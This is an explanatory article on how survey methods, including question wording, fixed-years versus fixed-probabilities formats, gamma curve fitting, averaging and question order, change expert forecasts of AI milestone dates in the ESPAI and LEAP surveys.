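# How survey design changes expert forecasts of AI milestone dates

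## How does a survey turn experts' answers into a forecast date?

An AI timeline survey asks specialists when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, from folding laundry to doing every job that people do. Such surveys go back to at least 2009, and their results usually reach the public as a single year. For example, a 2023 survey put the chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047 at 50%. Analysts computed that date from the answers of 1,714 researchers, who disagreed widely. They also made choices unrelated to AI: how to phrase the question, what curve to draw through each person's answers, and how to merge the curves.

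*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists two continuing series among the major surveys. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which has had four editions since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and asks its panel new questions in repeated waves. Neither is a tested way to predict the future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) notes that its respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill, and it treats their forecasts as one piece of evidence among several.

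### A forecast is a curve

An expert who is unsure when machines will be able to do some job might give three answers: a 10% chance that it happens within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20, and a 90% chance within 50. Together these show how unsure she is, which a single year would hide.

A probability here is the expert's degree of confidence, because nobody can rerun history to count how often the milestone arrives within 20 years. Her cumulative curve (statisticians call it a cumulative distribution function) shows, for every future year, her probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. It starts near zero and climbs, and it never falls because a milestone once reached stays reached. Her three answers are three points on this curve.

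The curve can be used to find the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability. At year 20, for example, the expert's probability is 50%. The year that matches a given probability is called a quantile. Her 10% quantile is 5 years and her 90% quantile is 50 years. Her 50% quantile, 20 years, is her median, so she thinks the milestone is as likely to come before that date as after it.

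Her curve is lopsided. She places 40 percentage points of probability in the 15 years between years 5 and 20, and spreads the next 40 points over the 30 years from year 20 to year 50. Statisticians call this long stretch on the late side right skew. Date forecasts are prone to it because the milestone cannot arrive before today, but there is no limit to how late it can be. Real survey answers have the same shape. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in ESPAI's 2016 edition, the median answers for the automation of all human labor were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance.

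The median and mean differ when the distribution of possible dates is skewed. The mean is the sum of each possible arrival date multiplied by its probability, so a long tail of distant dates makes the mean later without moving the median. If the imaginary expert changed her last answer from 50 years to 80, her mean would rise but her median would still be 20 years. Fitting the type of curve that ESPAI's analysts use to her original answers gives a mean of about 25 years. That curve rises fastest at around year 8, which could be called her "most likely" date. An analyst could therefore report 8, 20 or 25 years from the same answers, depending on which summary they chose.

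### From the questionnaire to the headline

Survey designers first define the milestone and decide what respondents will read before answering, including whether they will see anyone else's forecast. The designers also choose the question format. They can name a year and ask for the probability (a fixed-years question), or name a probability and ask for the year (a fixed-probabilities question). AI Impacts tested its wording on volunteers who thought aloud as they took the survey. Testing this way reveals misunderstandings, but it cannot show which of two clear wordings produces the better forecast.

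Each respondent then supplies two or three points (three in ESPAI). Half of ESPAI's respondents get fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and give a year for each. The other half get fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give a probability for each. The imaginary expert above was given fixed probabilities. If she had been given fixed years and held the same beliefs, she would have answered roughly 25%, 50% and 90%. In principle both forms sample the same curve, so the choice between them should not matter.

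Three points leave most of the curve undefined, so analysts fill it in with a formula. ESPAI's analysts fit a gamma distribution, a family of right-skewed curves that starts at zero and has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. Its density at time *t* is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) · *e*^(−*t*/*θ*). Two adjustable numbers generally cannot match three answers exactly, so the fit is approximate. For the imaginary expert, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.5 years come close, giving 10.5% at year 5, 51% at year 20 and 89% at year 50. The mean of this curve is *k* × *θ* = 1.5 × 16.5, or about the 25 years quoted above.

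The fitted curve also implies probabilities that she never gave. She said nothing about what happens after year 50, but the curve leaves less than a 1% chance that the milestone takes more than a century. Every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never come. Analysts can choose a more flexible family of curves, but AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of ESPAI data, rates the effect on the combined forecast as minimal.

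Next comes the merging of the individual curves. ESPAI's analysts take the mean of everyone's probabilities at each year. If the imaginary expert gives 50% by year 20 and a colleague gives 10%, the combined curve stands at 30% there. For *n* experts with curves *F*₁ to *F*ₙ, the combined curve is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*.

An analyst could instead take the middle expert's value. The same reanalysis rates the numerical effect of this switch as high, and confidence that it would be an improvement as very low.

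Finally, someone has to choose which points on the combined curve to report. The headline date is usually the year the curve crosses 50%, which in the 2023 survey was 2047, 24 years out. The same curve crossed 10% in 2027, so a newspaper that led with that year would have been quoting the same forecast. Reporting a range means choosing two points. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the bars in the charts run from the year of 25% probability to the year of 75%.

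Changes in the analysis can move a published forecast date even when no respondent changes an answer. AI Impacts first published the 50% year from its 2022 survey as 2059. The preprint gives 2060 for the same survey, and a footnote attributes the difference to small changes in the code and better data cleaning. A one-year difference is trivial in a forecast this imprecise.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

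AI Impacts invites every researcher it can reach who published in the previous year at a set of leading AI venues. Before 2023, these were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR, which brought the mailing list to about 20,000 people. According to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts tried to keep people with strong views from dominating the sample by describing the topic vaguely ("the future of AI progress"), offering about $50 and sending repeated reminders. About 15% of those contacted took part in 2023.

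AI Impacts shows most questions to only a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so that the survey can cover more topics without taking each person long. In 2023, each respondent forecast dates for four of 39 narrow tasks, which gave about 250 forecasts per task. Some questions have few answers because few people were shown them, not because people skipped questions they disliked. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Each respondent is also randomly assigned to answer in either years or probabilities, and keeps the same form throughout to avoid switching between the two.

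Two questions concern AI that can do all human work. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Either milestone can therefore be reached while most offices and factories still employ people. In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. The forecast date for FAOL was 2116, about 70 years later than the date for HLMI, even though the two milestones sound nearly the same.

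The headline dates for HLMI, by edition, are these:

| Edition | Respondents | Venues | Year of 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2059 (later recalculated as 2060) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 2042 |

The forecast date hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then became 13 years earlier in a single year. AI Impacts also tripled the number of venues it recruited from that year, which could have affected the result, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions. Among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities form, the change was far too large to put down to chance (*p* = .0001 on Yuen's test, which limits the influence of extreme answers). The questions were nearly identical in both years, so the best explanation is that researchers changed their minds between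 the two surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out.

The 2042 figure comes from answers that AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers were 21 months old on publication, so they don't show the field's opinion in late 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account in the Hungarian business press, reports that the survey team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. The team received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and 1,580 remained after the analysts removed people invited by mistake. The team thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues.

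The forecast date moved from 2047 to 2042, and changes in the survey's questions or analysis could explain some of that. The questions probably changed little, if at all. Shortly before the results came out, AI Impacts wrote that it had used almost entirely identical questions every year, apart from small edits to task descriptions and some additions. It is less clear whether the analysis changed. AI Impacts had announced that it would run later editions through the code from the reanalysis, which lets the user choose the family of curves and how to merge them. The reanalysis's own ratings suggest that a new family would barely matter, but switching from the mean to the median expert would. Portfolio presents the four dates as one series and mentions no change of method. Reading the five-year fall as a change of opinion therefore assumes that AI Impacts kept averaging the curves as before.

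### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

ESPAI surveys a new sample each time, while the Forecasting Research Institute returns to the same panel to track how one group's forecasts change. The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Its survey waves follow each other quickly. The ninth ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and earlier waves covered robotics, the economy, security, AI research and timelines.

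Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, which ESPAI respondents mostly do not. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1.7 million words of these explanations to find out why panelists forecast fast or slow progress. They also found that roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

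LEAP and ESPAI calculate their headline dates differently. In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2030 for the median expert, 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the public. The 2030 date is the year by which the median expert sees a 50% chance. ESPAI's 2047 is the year when the average of all respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, so it need not match any one expert's forecast.

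Some LEAP questions ask panelists to forecast the panel's own later verdict, and the Forecasting Research Institute once made a mistake in the final step, when it put the result of such a question into words. It had described a scenario of "rapid" progress and asked what share of the panel would pick it, in 2030, as the closest match to the state of AI. The average answer was 23%. The report at first presented this as the probability that the scenario would come true, but an expert can be certain that rapid progress will not happen and still expect a quarter of her colleagues to say that it has. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it restored the original meaning after a critic who writes as titotal objected.

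## Does asking for a year give a different date from asking for a probability?

Asking for a year gives a much earlier date than asking for a probability. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 ESPAI, respondents asked for the year at which HLMI reached a given probability (fixed-probabilities questions) put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year (fixed-years questions) put it 34 years away. AI Impacts had assigned half the sample to each type of question at random, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions. The headline date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

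### Why the two forms should agree

The two versions of the question in the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) differ little in wording. Half of the sample read "How many years until you expect" a 10%, 50% or 90% probability of HLMI existing. The other half read "How likely is it that HLMI exists" in 10, 20 or 40 years. Both groups were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

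Both question forms ask for points on the same probability curve, so one person's answers to them should agree. A group's median answers should agree too. Suppose the median answer to the 50% question is 20 years. Half of the group have curves that reach 50% by year 20, and the other half have curves that get there later. If asked about year 20, the first half would give 50% or more and the second half would give less, so the median answer would be about 50%. We can therefore compare the raw answers from the two forms directly, without assuming a formula for the curves or averaging them.

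### What respondents answered

These are the raw HLMI answers from 2023, as AI Impacts lists them in its reanalysis. The middle 70% of answers fall between the 15th and 85th percentiles.

| The question names | 15th percentile | Median answer | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% probability | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
| 50% probability | 7 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| 90% probability | 15 years | 50 years | 100 years |
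| 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

In the fixed-probabilities half, the median respondent gave 20 years for a 50% chance. In the fixed-years half, the median probability was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. A 10% chance also came sooner in the fixed-probabilities half, after 5 years rather than 10.

Curve fitting did not create this gap. The mean fixed-years answer was 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40. A straight line between those points crosses 50% at about 35 years, close to the 34 years that Grace and colleagues got from fitted curves.

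The gap is just as clear for a single occupation. Among respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. Among those who were given probabilities and asked for years, only about 15% named a year later than 2043 for a 50% chance.

AI Impacts first saw the effect in 2016. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI when respondents were asked for a year, but a median probability of only 30% at 40 years when they were asked for a probability. For surgeons, the half of the sample asked for a year gave a 90% chance within 50 years, while the half asked for a probability gave 50%. For AI researchers, the figures at 50 years were 50% and 10%. A regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that controlled for region, gender, citations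 and seniority implies that asking for a year (the fixed-probabilities form) shortened a respondent's median wait for HLMI by about 29% (*p* = 0.044).

While preparing that survey, AI Impacts also tested its questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their answers showed the same gap on most of the questions, so it is not limited to AI researchers. Still, AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* describes the evidence from both groups as modest.

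The 2016 answers about narrow tasks are less uniform, and they help to locate the gap. For 28 of the 32 tasks, the median fixed-probabilities respondent expected a 90% chance within 20 years. The median fixed-years answer at 20 years should then have been at least 90%, but for 21 of those 28 tasks it was lower. The most extreme case was beating the best Go players after training on no more games than they had played. One half gave this a 90% chance within 19.5 years, and the other gave it 25% within 20. (Only 42 people answered about Go, so the exact size of that gap means little.)

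The two question forms gave more similar answers around the 50% mark. For fifteen tasks, the median date given for a 50% chance was exactly 10 years away. When the question instead asked for the probability at 10 years, the median answer was below 50% for seven of these tasks, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three. For narrow tasks, then, the answers differ mostly on how soon the milestone becomes nearly certain, while for HLMI they differ across the whole curve.

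### Why might fixed years produce later dates?

Psychologists had noticed differences between the two forms before ESPAI existed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites two works on drawing a full curve from a few judgments, a conference paper by Tidwell, Wallsten and Moore and a 2016 article by Wallsten and colleagues. Based on these, it reports that the forms give different answers and that there is no clear guidance on which is more accurate. It does not describe the differences. They may not have involved one form giving later dates, because AI Impacts writes in *Chance date bias* that it has not seen this bias elsewhere.

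ESPAI's design can show that the form of the question affects the forecast dates, but not why. Half the respondents are given three years and asked for probabilities, and the other half are given three probabilities and asked for years, so any feature of either set could cause the difference.

**Anchoring** is people's tendency to pull their estimates towards a number they have just seen. A respondent who would have said 5 years might read "10 years, 20 years, 50 years" as a hint that long waits are normal. The probabilities in the other form could also anchor answers, since asking for a 90% date implies that such a date exists. Experiments on other uncertain quantities have found that preset intervals do anchor people's answers. Whether this happens in ESPAI is unknown, because AI Impacts has never randomly varied the years or the probabilities. The HLMI question stops at 40 years where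 the others stop at 50, a mistake from an early edition that AI Impacts kept for consistency. But no respondent saw it with 50 years, so there is nothing to compare it with.

**The range of years offered.** ESPAI usually asks how likely a milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years, which divides the future into four periods. People tend to spread probability too evenly across whatever categories they are shown, a habit called partition dependence. A perfectly even spread would give 25% by year 10, 50% by year 20 and 75% by year 50. For a task that most people expect soon, a pull towards those numbers lowers the answers and makes the forecast later. For FAOL, it should raise the answers and make the forecast earlier, because the median answers in 2023 were 0%, 2% and 10%. But the fixed-years form gave the later forecast for FAOL as well. Partition dependence could therefore explain some of the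 gap for near milestones, but not for the most distant ones.

The choice of years can still affect accuracy. *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, a dissertation that Wallsten co-supervised, studied forecasts of when events would happen. Groups forecast more accurately when each member got randomly chosen dates than when everyone got the same ones. The suggested reason is that errors from partition dependence average out when the dates are random. ESPAI gives everyone in the fixed-years half the same dates for a given question.

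**Round numbers.** In 2016, 13 of the 32 narrow tasks had median dates of either 5, 10 and 15 years or 5, 10 and 20 years in the fixed-probabilities form. Many respondents seem to have counted up in fives. For the same 13 tasks, the median fixed-years answers at 10 years ranged from 20% to 65%, so respondents given that form did see differences between the tasks. Counting in fives would also put the 90% date too close to the 50% date, which is consistent with where the gap between the two forms is widest for narrow tasks. It fits HLMI less well, because the median dates there were 5, 20 and 50 years, which already put the 90% date long after the 50% date, and because the two forms also disagree about the 50% date.

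People also usually give too narrow a range for an uncertain quantity, a related habit called overprecision. This would make the 90% date earlier and the 10% date later. For HLMI, the fixed-probabilities form gave the earlier 10% date, so overprecision cannot be the main cause there.

**Respondents may be reluctant to give high probabilities.** The fixed-probabilities form gives them the 90% and asks for a year, while the fixed-years form requires them to write down a high number themselves. The wide gap between the forms at high probabilities for narrow tasks supports this explanation. But respondents did not avoid high numbers altogether. In 2016 the median answer at 50 years was 99% or more for 12 of the 32 tasks, and in 2023 more than a quarter of the fixed-years respondents gave retail salespeople a 100% chance by 2073. Reluctance also cannot explain why the two groups disagree about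 when the probability of HLMI reaches 10%.

Some fixed-years respondents may have misread the question and given the chance for each separate period instead of the running total. That would make their later probabilities too low and their forecasts too late. Grace and colleagues found 196 respondents in 2023 whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for a running total. Seven of them gave answers that added up to 100%, as if they had split the future into periods. The analysts removed these answers, but they would have missed anyone who made the same mistake with rising numbers. Respondents could also misread the other form. For narrow tasks it labels 90% "a high chance", which they might take more loosely than the number. That label can't fully explain the gap between the two forms, because the 2022 HLMI question used bare percentages and that edition also showed the gap.

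No single explanation fits every milestone. Respondents tend to round to multiples of five and avoid high probabilities, which together explain much of the pattern in the narrow tasks. Neither habit explains why the HLMI forecast is later along the entire curve.

### How the headline depends on the weighting

Raw answers from the two forms cannot simply be averaged, since one set is in years and the other in percentages, so ESPAI's analysts average the fitted curves instead. If *F*ₚ is the average curve from the fixed-probabilities half and *F*ᵧ the one from the fixed-years half, the combined curve is

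*F*(*t*) = *w* · *F*ₚ(*t*) + (1 − *w*) · *F*ᵧ(*t*).

The analysts weighted the two halves equally (*w* = 1/2), so the combined curve crosses 50% in the year when the halves average 50%. In 2023 that was year 24. Judging by the raw means, the fixed-years half was at roughly 39% by then, so the fixed-probabilities half must have been at about 61%.

The 2023 headline date would have been 2040 if it had used only the fixed-probabilities answers, and 2057 if it had used only the fixed-years answers. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change in the headline date between 2022 and 2023. But the weighting did not cause that change. Grace and colleagues point out that even the later 2023 forecast, at 34 years away, was nearer than the combined 2022 forecast, at 37 years away.

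Both the 2016 and 2023 papers average the answers from the two question forms because, they say, nobody knows which form is more accurate. This is a reasonable hedge. If one form is right and the other wrong, averaging avoids the full error but guarantees part of it. If both are wrong in the same direction, averaging does not correct the error. Since the equal weights are based only on not knowing which form is better, a survey that used just one form would have had as much evidence behind it.

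Instead of combining the answers, a survey could publish a separate date for each question wording. In its reanalysis, AI Impacts acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it changes this much with the wording. But it argues that readers need a combined result and that the separate ones should also be available. Grace and colleagues treat such effects as evidence that even the averaged answers are not an accurate guide.

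Comparisons between surveys need separate results for each form of the question. Earlier surveys of HLMI dates had mostly used the fixed-probabilities form, and AI Impacts compared them only with its own fixed-probabilities answers from 2016. A blended date would have made the researchers surveyed in 2016 look more cautious than those surveyed earlier, partly because half of them had answered a different question.

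### What would show which form is more accurate?

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment to date, in which 1,147 people forecast quantities unrelated to AI, such as the dollar–ruble exchange rate. Participants answered some questions by naming the value that matched each of five fixed probabilities, and others by dividing 100% among five fixed ranges of values.

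The fixed-probabilities form was better at identifying skilled forecasters. With that form, people's accuracy in the first survey correlated at 0.58 with their accuracy in the last, compared with 0.26 for the other form. These correlations measure reliability and don't show that the forecasts were closer to the truth, because the researchers scored the two forms by different rules. The fixed-probabilities form also confused some people, who gave values in an impossible order.

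To compare accuracy, researchers would need to score both halves of a randomly split sample by one rule, on the same milestones and dates. A common rule sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In 2016, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities half gave AI a 50% chance of working out the physical laws of a virtual world within 10 years, while the median in the other half was 20%. The fixed-probabilities half would have the lower penalty if AI managed it in time (0.25 against 0.64) and the higher one if it did not (0.25 against 0.04). The ten-year deadlines from that survey passed in mid-2026, so researchers can now score its forecasts for narrow tasks this way.

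A few dozen AI tasks would not be enough to show which question form is more accurate, because AI tasks tend to be achieved early or late together. If AI has progressed faster than nearly everyone expected, the form that produces earlier dates will be more accurate on most tasks, even if it has no advantage in general. A convincing test would need milestones from many technologies, including some that developed more slowly than expected.

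## Do earlier questions change the answers to later ones?

In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents gave dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before they forecast the full automation of labor (FAOL). Those who forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) did not have to answer the occupation questions first, and their date was about 70 years earlier. Experiments on other topics have found that an earlier question can change a later answer. But everyone who forecast FAOL had already answered the occupation questions, so ESPAI's data cannot show how much of the gap comes from question order.

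### How an earlier question can act

The simplest way an earlier question can change a later answer is by giving people a number to anchor on. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), by the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, describes an experiment on people attending his courses. He told them that 18.8 million people in England and Wales had given an answer other than "Christian" to the 2011 census question on religion, and asked how many of these were Muslim. One group gave the probability that the number was above 8 million, then the probability that it was above 2 million. The other group answered in the reverse order. Nobody could see the second question before answering the first, or go back to the first afterwards.

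About 90 people took each version. Those who started with 8 million gave higher average probabilities on both questions, and this pattern held in all ten courses, with a single exception in one. O'Hagan assigned the versions at random within each course, so the order probably caused the difference, although the participants were not a random sample of any population. Similarly, someone who has just written "50 years" for surgeons may start from 50 when estimating the date for all occupations.

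An earlier question can also bring to mind something that the respondent would have overlooked. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. As O'Hagan recounts, one group divided the probability among seven categories of fault. The other group saw only the first three, plus "all other problems", and gave those three a higher probability than the first group did. People gave too little weight to the faults that "all other problems" included but didn't name.

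Just before the FAOL question, ESPAI asks respondents to think of a job that will be among the last to be automated. An earlier HLMI questionnaire, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), starts by asking which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. The first question might make the milestone seem further away by drawing attention to obstacles, and the second might make it seem nearer by drawing attention to ways around them, but neither survey tested this.

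Breaking a milestone into parts also limits the answers a consistent person can give about the whole. FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable, including surgeon, so someone who gives a 20% chance that surgeons will be automatable within 20 years cannot give FAOL more than 20% over the same period. If she had never thought about surgeons, she might have said 30%. People who want their answers to agree will keep to such limits even when the earlier answer was a guess.

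Fatigue depends on the number of earlier questions, whatever their content. Tired respondents may skip questions or write down the first round number they think of. ESPAI takes about 15 minutes, and AI Impacts reports that 95% of people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the final page. People most often skipped the question about automating AI researchers, but 90% of those who saw it answered. Few people gave up, but some could have answered later questions carelessly.

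### The gap between tasks and occupations

HLMI concerns every task and FAOL concerns every occupation. Forecasts for the two have been far apart in all four editions. Grace and colleagues report the forecast dates for the first three, and Portfolio reports those for the fourth.

| Edition | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
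| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates also seem to be in the wrong order. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

The gap also appears in the raw answers that AI Impacts published for 2023, so curve fitting did not create it. Among respondents who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. AI Impacts decided at random who got which question, so differences in the respondents' opinions cannot explain a gap this large. The gap must come from the questions, but they differ in several ways at once.

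Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption," so people forecasting FAOL could allow for a war or some other collapse. Rough arithmetic suggests that this explains only a small part of the gap. The mean probability at 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If the two milestones were the same event, and a disruption would prevent it entirely, the chance of avoiding a disruption would have to be about 12.3 / 34.7, or 35%. Respondents would therefore have to expect science to collapse within 20 years with a probability of 65%. The 10-year answers (18.3% and 6.0%) imply a 67% chance of collapse within a decade. Hardly anyone is that pessimistic, and if disruptions only delayed the milestone, their probability would have to be even higher.

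Respondents may also have understood the two definitions differently. After testing the questions on volunteers, Grace and colleagues suspected that some people take FAOL to require that employers adopt the machines. The FAOL question tells respondents to think of feasibility instead, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by specialists, still describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment". Respondents in a hurry could easily have made the same mistake.

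Grace and colleagues also suggest that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The jobs respondents named as among the last to be automated offer little support for this. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). Healthcare involves a lot of physical work, but most of the others are largely desk jobs.

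That leaves the occupation questions, which could have made the FAOL forecast later by anchoring respondents on distant dates, drawing their attention to difficult jobs, or limiting which dates they could give without contradicting their earlier answers. Grace and colleagues mention question order as a possible cause but say they do not know what accounts for the gap. According to Portfolio, the survey team still could not explain it in the latest edition.

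An order effect would not make the FAOL date the wrong one. It is sensible to think about surgeons and other hard cases before forecasting when all work will be automated, and people who went straight to the HLMI question may have forgotten those cases. But the designers chose the four occupations, and a different four might have produced a different date.

In its reanalysis, AI Impacts merged the HLMI and FAOL questions into a single forecast, partly because it found that the HLMI dates had received far more publicity. The merged curve reaches 50% in 2073 when it is based on the median expert instead of the mean. A single date prevents people from quoting whichever result they prefer, but if the two groups of respondents had different events in mind, it doesn't forecast either event.

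### An experiment to separate the causes

A survey could separate these causes by varying them independently. Half the respondents would read about "tasks" and half about "occupations". Within each group, a random half would answer the questions on specific jobs before the main forecast, and the rest after it. A random half of each of the four resulting groups would also get the instruction to assume no disruption. This makes eight versions of the survey, and ESPAI has used only two of them.

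To measure the effect of order, analysts would compare everyone who saw the specific jobs first with everyone who saw them later. Both groups would contain the same mix of wordings and instructions, so neither could cause a difference between the groups. Analysts can use the same data to measure the effects of the wording and of the instruction in the same way. They should also check whether the effects depend on each other, because the job questions might affect people's answers more if they then read about "occupations".

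All eight versions should name the same years, unlike the current HLMI and FAOL questions. Respondents who answer the job questions later reach the main forecast sooner and less tired. Giving them a block of unrelated questions of about the same length before the forecast would fix that.

Random assignment can show that asking about "occupations" leads to later dates than asking about "tasks", but it can't show how respondents interpreted those words. To find out, researchers could ask respondents afterwards whether they had assumed that employers were using the machines and whether they had counted physical work.

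Existing data may allow an easier test. Each respondent in 2023 forecast when AI would be able to do four narrow tasks. Respondents expected some tasks soon, but their combined forecast for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was 27 years. If the tasks were grouped at random, analysts could take everyone who forecast laundry folding, for example, and compare those whose other tasks seemed distant with those whose other tasks seemed near. Anchoring would make the first group's laundry dates later. AI Impacts has put the anonymized answers online, so anyone can try this. The comparison would show whether the other questions affect a forecast, but isolating the effect of earlier questions would require a record of the order in which each person saw them.

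### Extremes first or the median first?

The order of questions may also matter within a single forecast. Researchers often ask for a best estimate before a range, and people may then stay too close to that estimate. This is one possible reason for overprecision, the habit of giving too narrow a range. O'Hagan reports that in some studies as few as 65% of people's 95% ranges contained the true value.

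Some formal procedures for interviewing experts therefore begin with the extremes. In SHELF, which O'Hagan uses, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values before the median. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), they give a lower bound, an upper bound and then a best estimate. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) notes that many researchers ask for bounds on a probability mainly because doing so should improve the best estimate, but adds that this benefit still needs confirmation.

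A small experiment by O'Hagan suggests that starting with the extremes does not always widen a range. He asked people on a course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow Airport, a trip that Google Maps estimated at 33 minutes in usual traffic. One group first gave a time they were 95% confident the trip would not exceed, then a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. The other group gave the limits in reverse order. The first answer averaged about 90 minutes in both groups, even though they were estimating different limits. The group that started with the 95% limit then adjusted upwards for the second answer, and the other group adjusted downwards.

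People put the 95% limit at about 90 minutes when they gave it first, and lower when they gave the more extreme limit first, so starting with the more extreme limit made the 95% range narrower. O'Hagan asked only one small class and did not ask for a median, so his result doesn't show whether SHELF's order works better than starting with the median. But it suggests that people hardly distinguish "95%" from "almost sure" until they have to give both.

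ESPAI lists the probabilities or years in rising order, rather than starting with the median or both extremes, so the median comes second in the fixed-probabilities form. Anchoring would then push the two forms of the question in opposite directions. Respondents who give years start with the 10% date, their earliest, which could pull their other dates earlier. Respondents who give probabilities start with the chance within 10 years, their lowest, which could pull their other probabilities down and so make their forecasts later. The 17-year gap between the two forms is in this direction, with later forecasts from respondents who give probabilities.

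Anchoring on the first answer can explain at most part of the gap, because answers to the two forms already differ on when HLMI reaches a 10% chance, and no earlier date or probability for HLMI could have anchored that first answer. Seeing all three boxes at once would also weaken anchoring, since people could go back and revise. Reversing the question order for a random half of each group would test whether anchoring contributes to the gap. If it does, answers to the two forms should move closer together.

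### Are LEAP's scenarios an anchor?

Answer options can act as anchors too, and critics have accused LEAP of setting one. The scenario question described earlier offered only "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress as options for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can book a family vacation as well as a good travel agent. Robots in some homes can make coffee and unload a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people.

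In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow (2025) called this scenario "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people in all areas.) Yarrow worried that panelists could treat this much progress as the minimum because the survey called it "slow" and offered nothing slower. Yarrow would have made the lowest option one in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly.

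Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, defended the question in the comments. Panelists had to predict which scenario their colleagues would choose as the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The question was one of many in LEAP, and others allowed for a wider range of outcomes. Some people had told the institute that AI had already reached the slow scenario. His team had tried a version that described current capabilities, but a longer survey tires people and makes their answers worse.

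Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that panelists would have given the slow scenario a larger share if it had struck them as wildly ambitious. On average, experts expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow" and 23% to choose "rapid", which leaves about half for "moderate". Yarrow replied that nobody can measure the effect of a question's wording from only one version of the question. A large share for "slow" could equally have been taken as proof that panelists had not been swayed by the wording.

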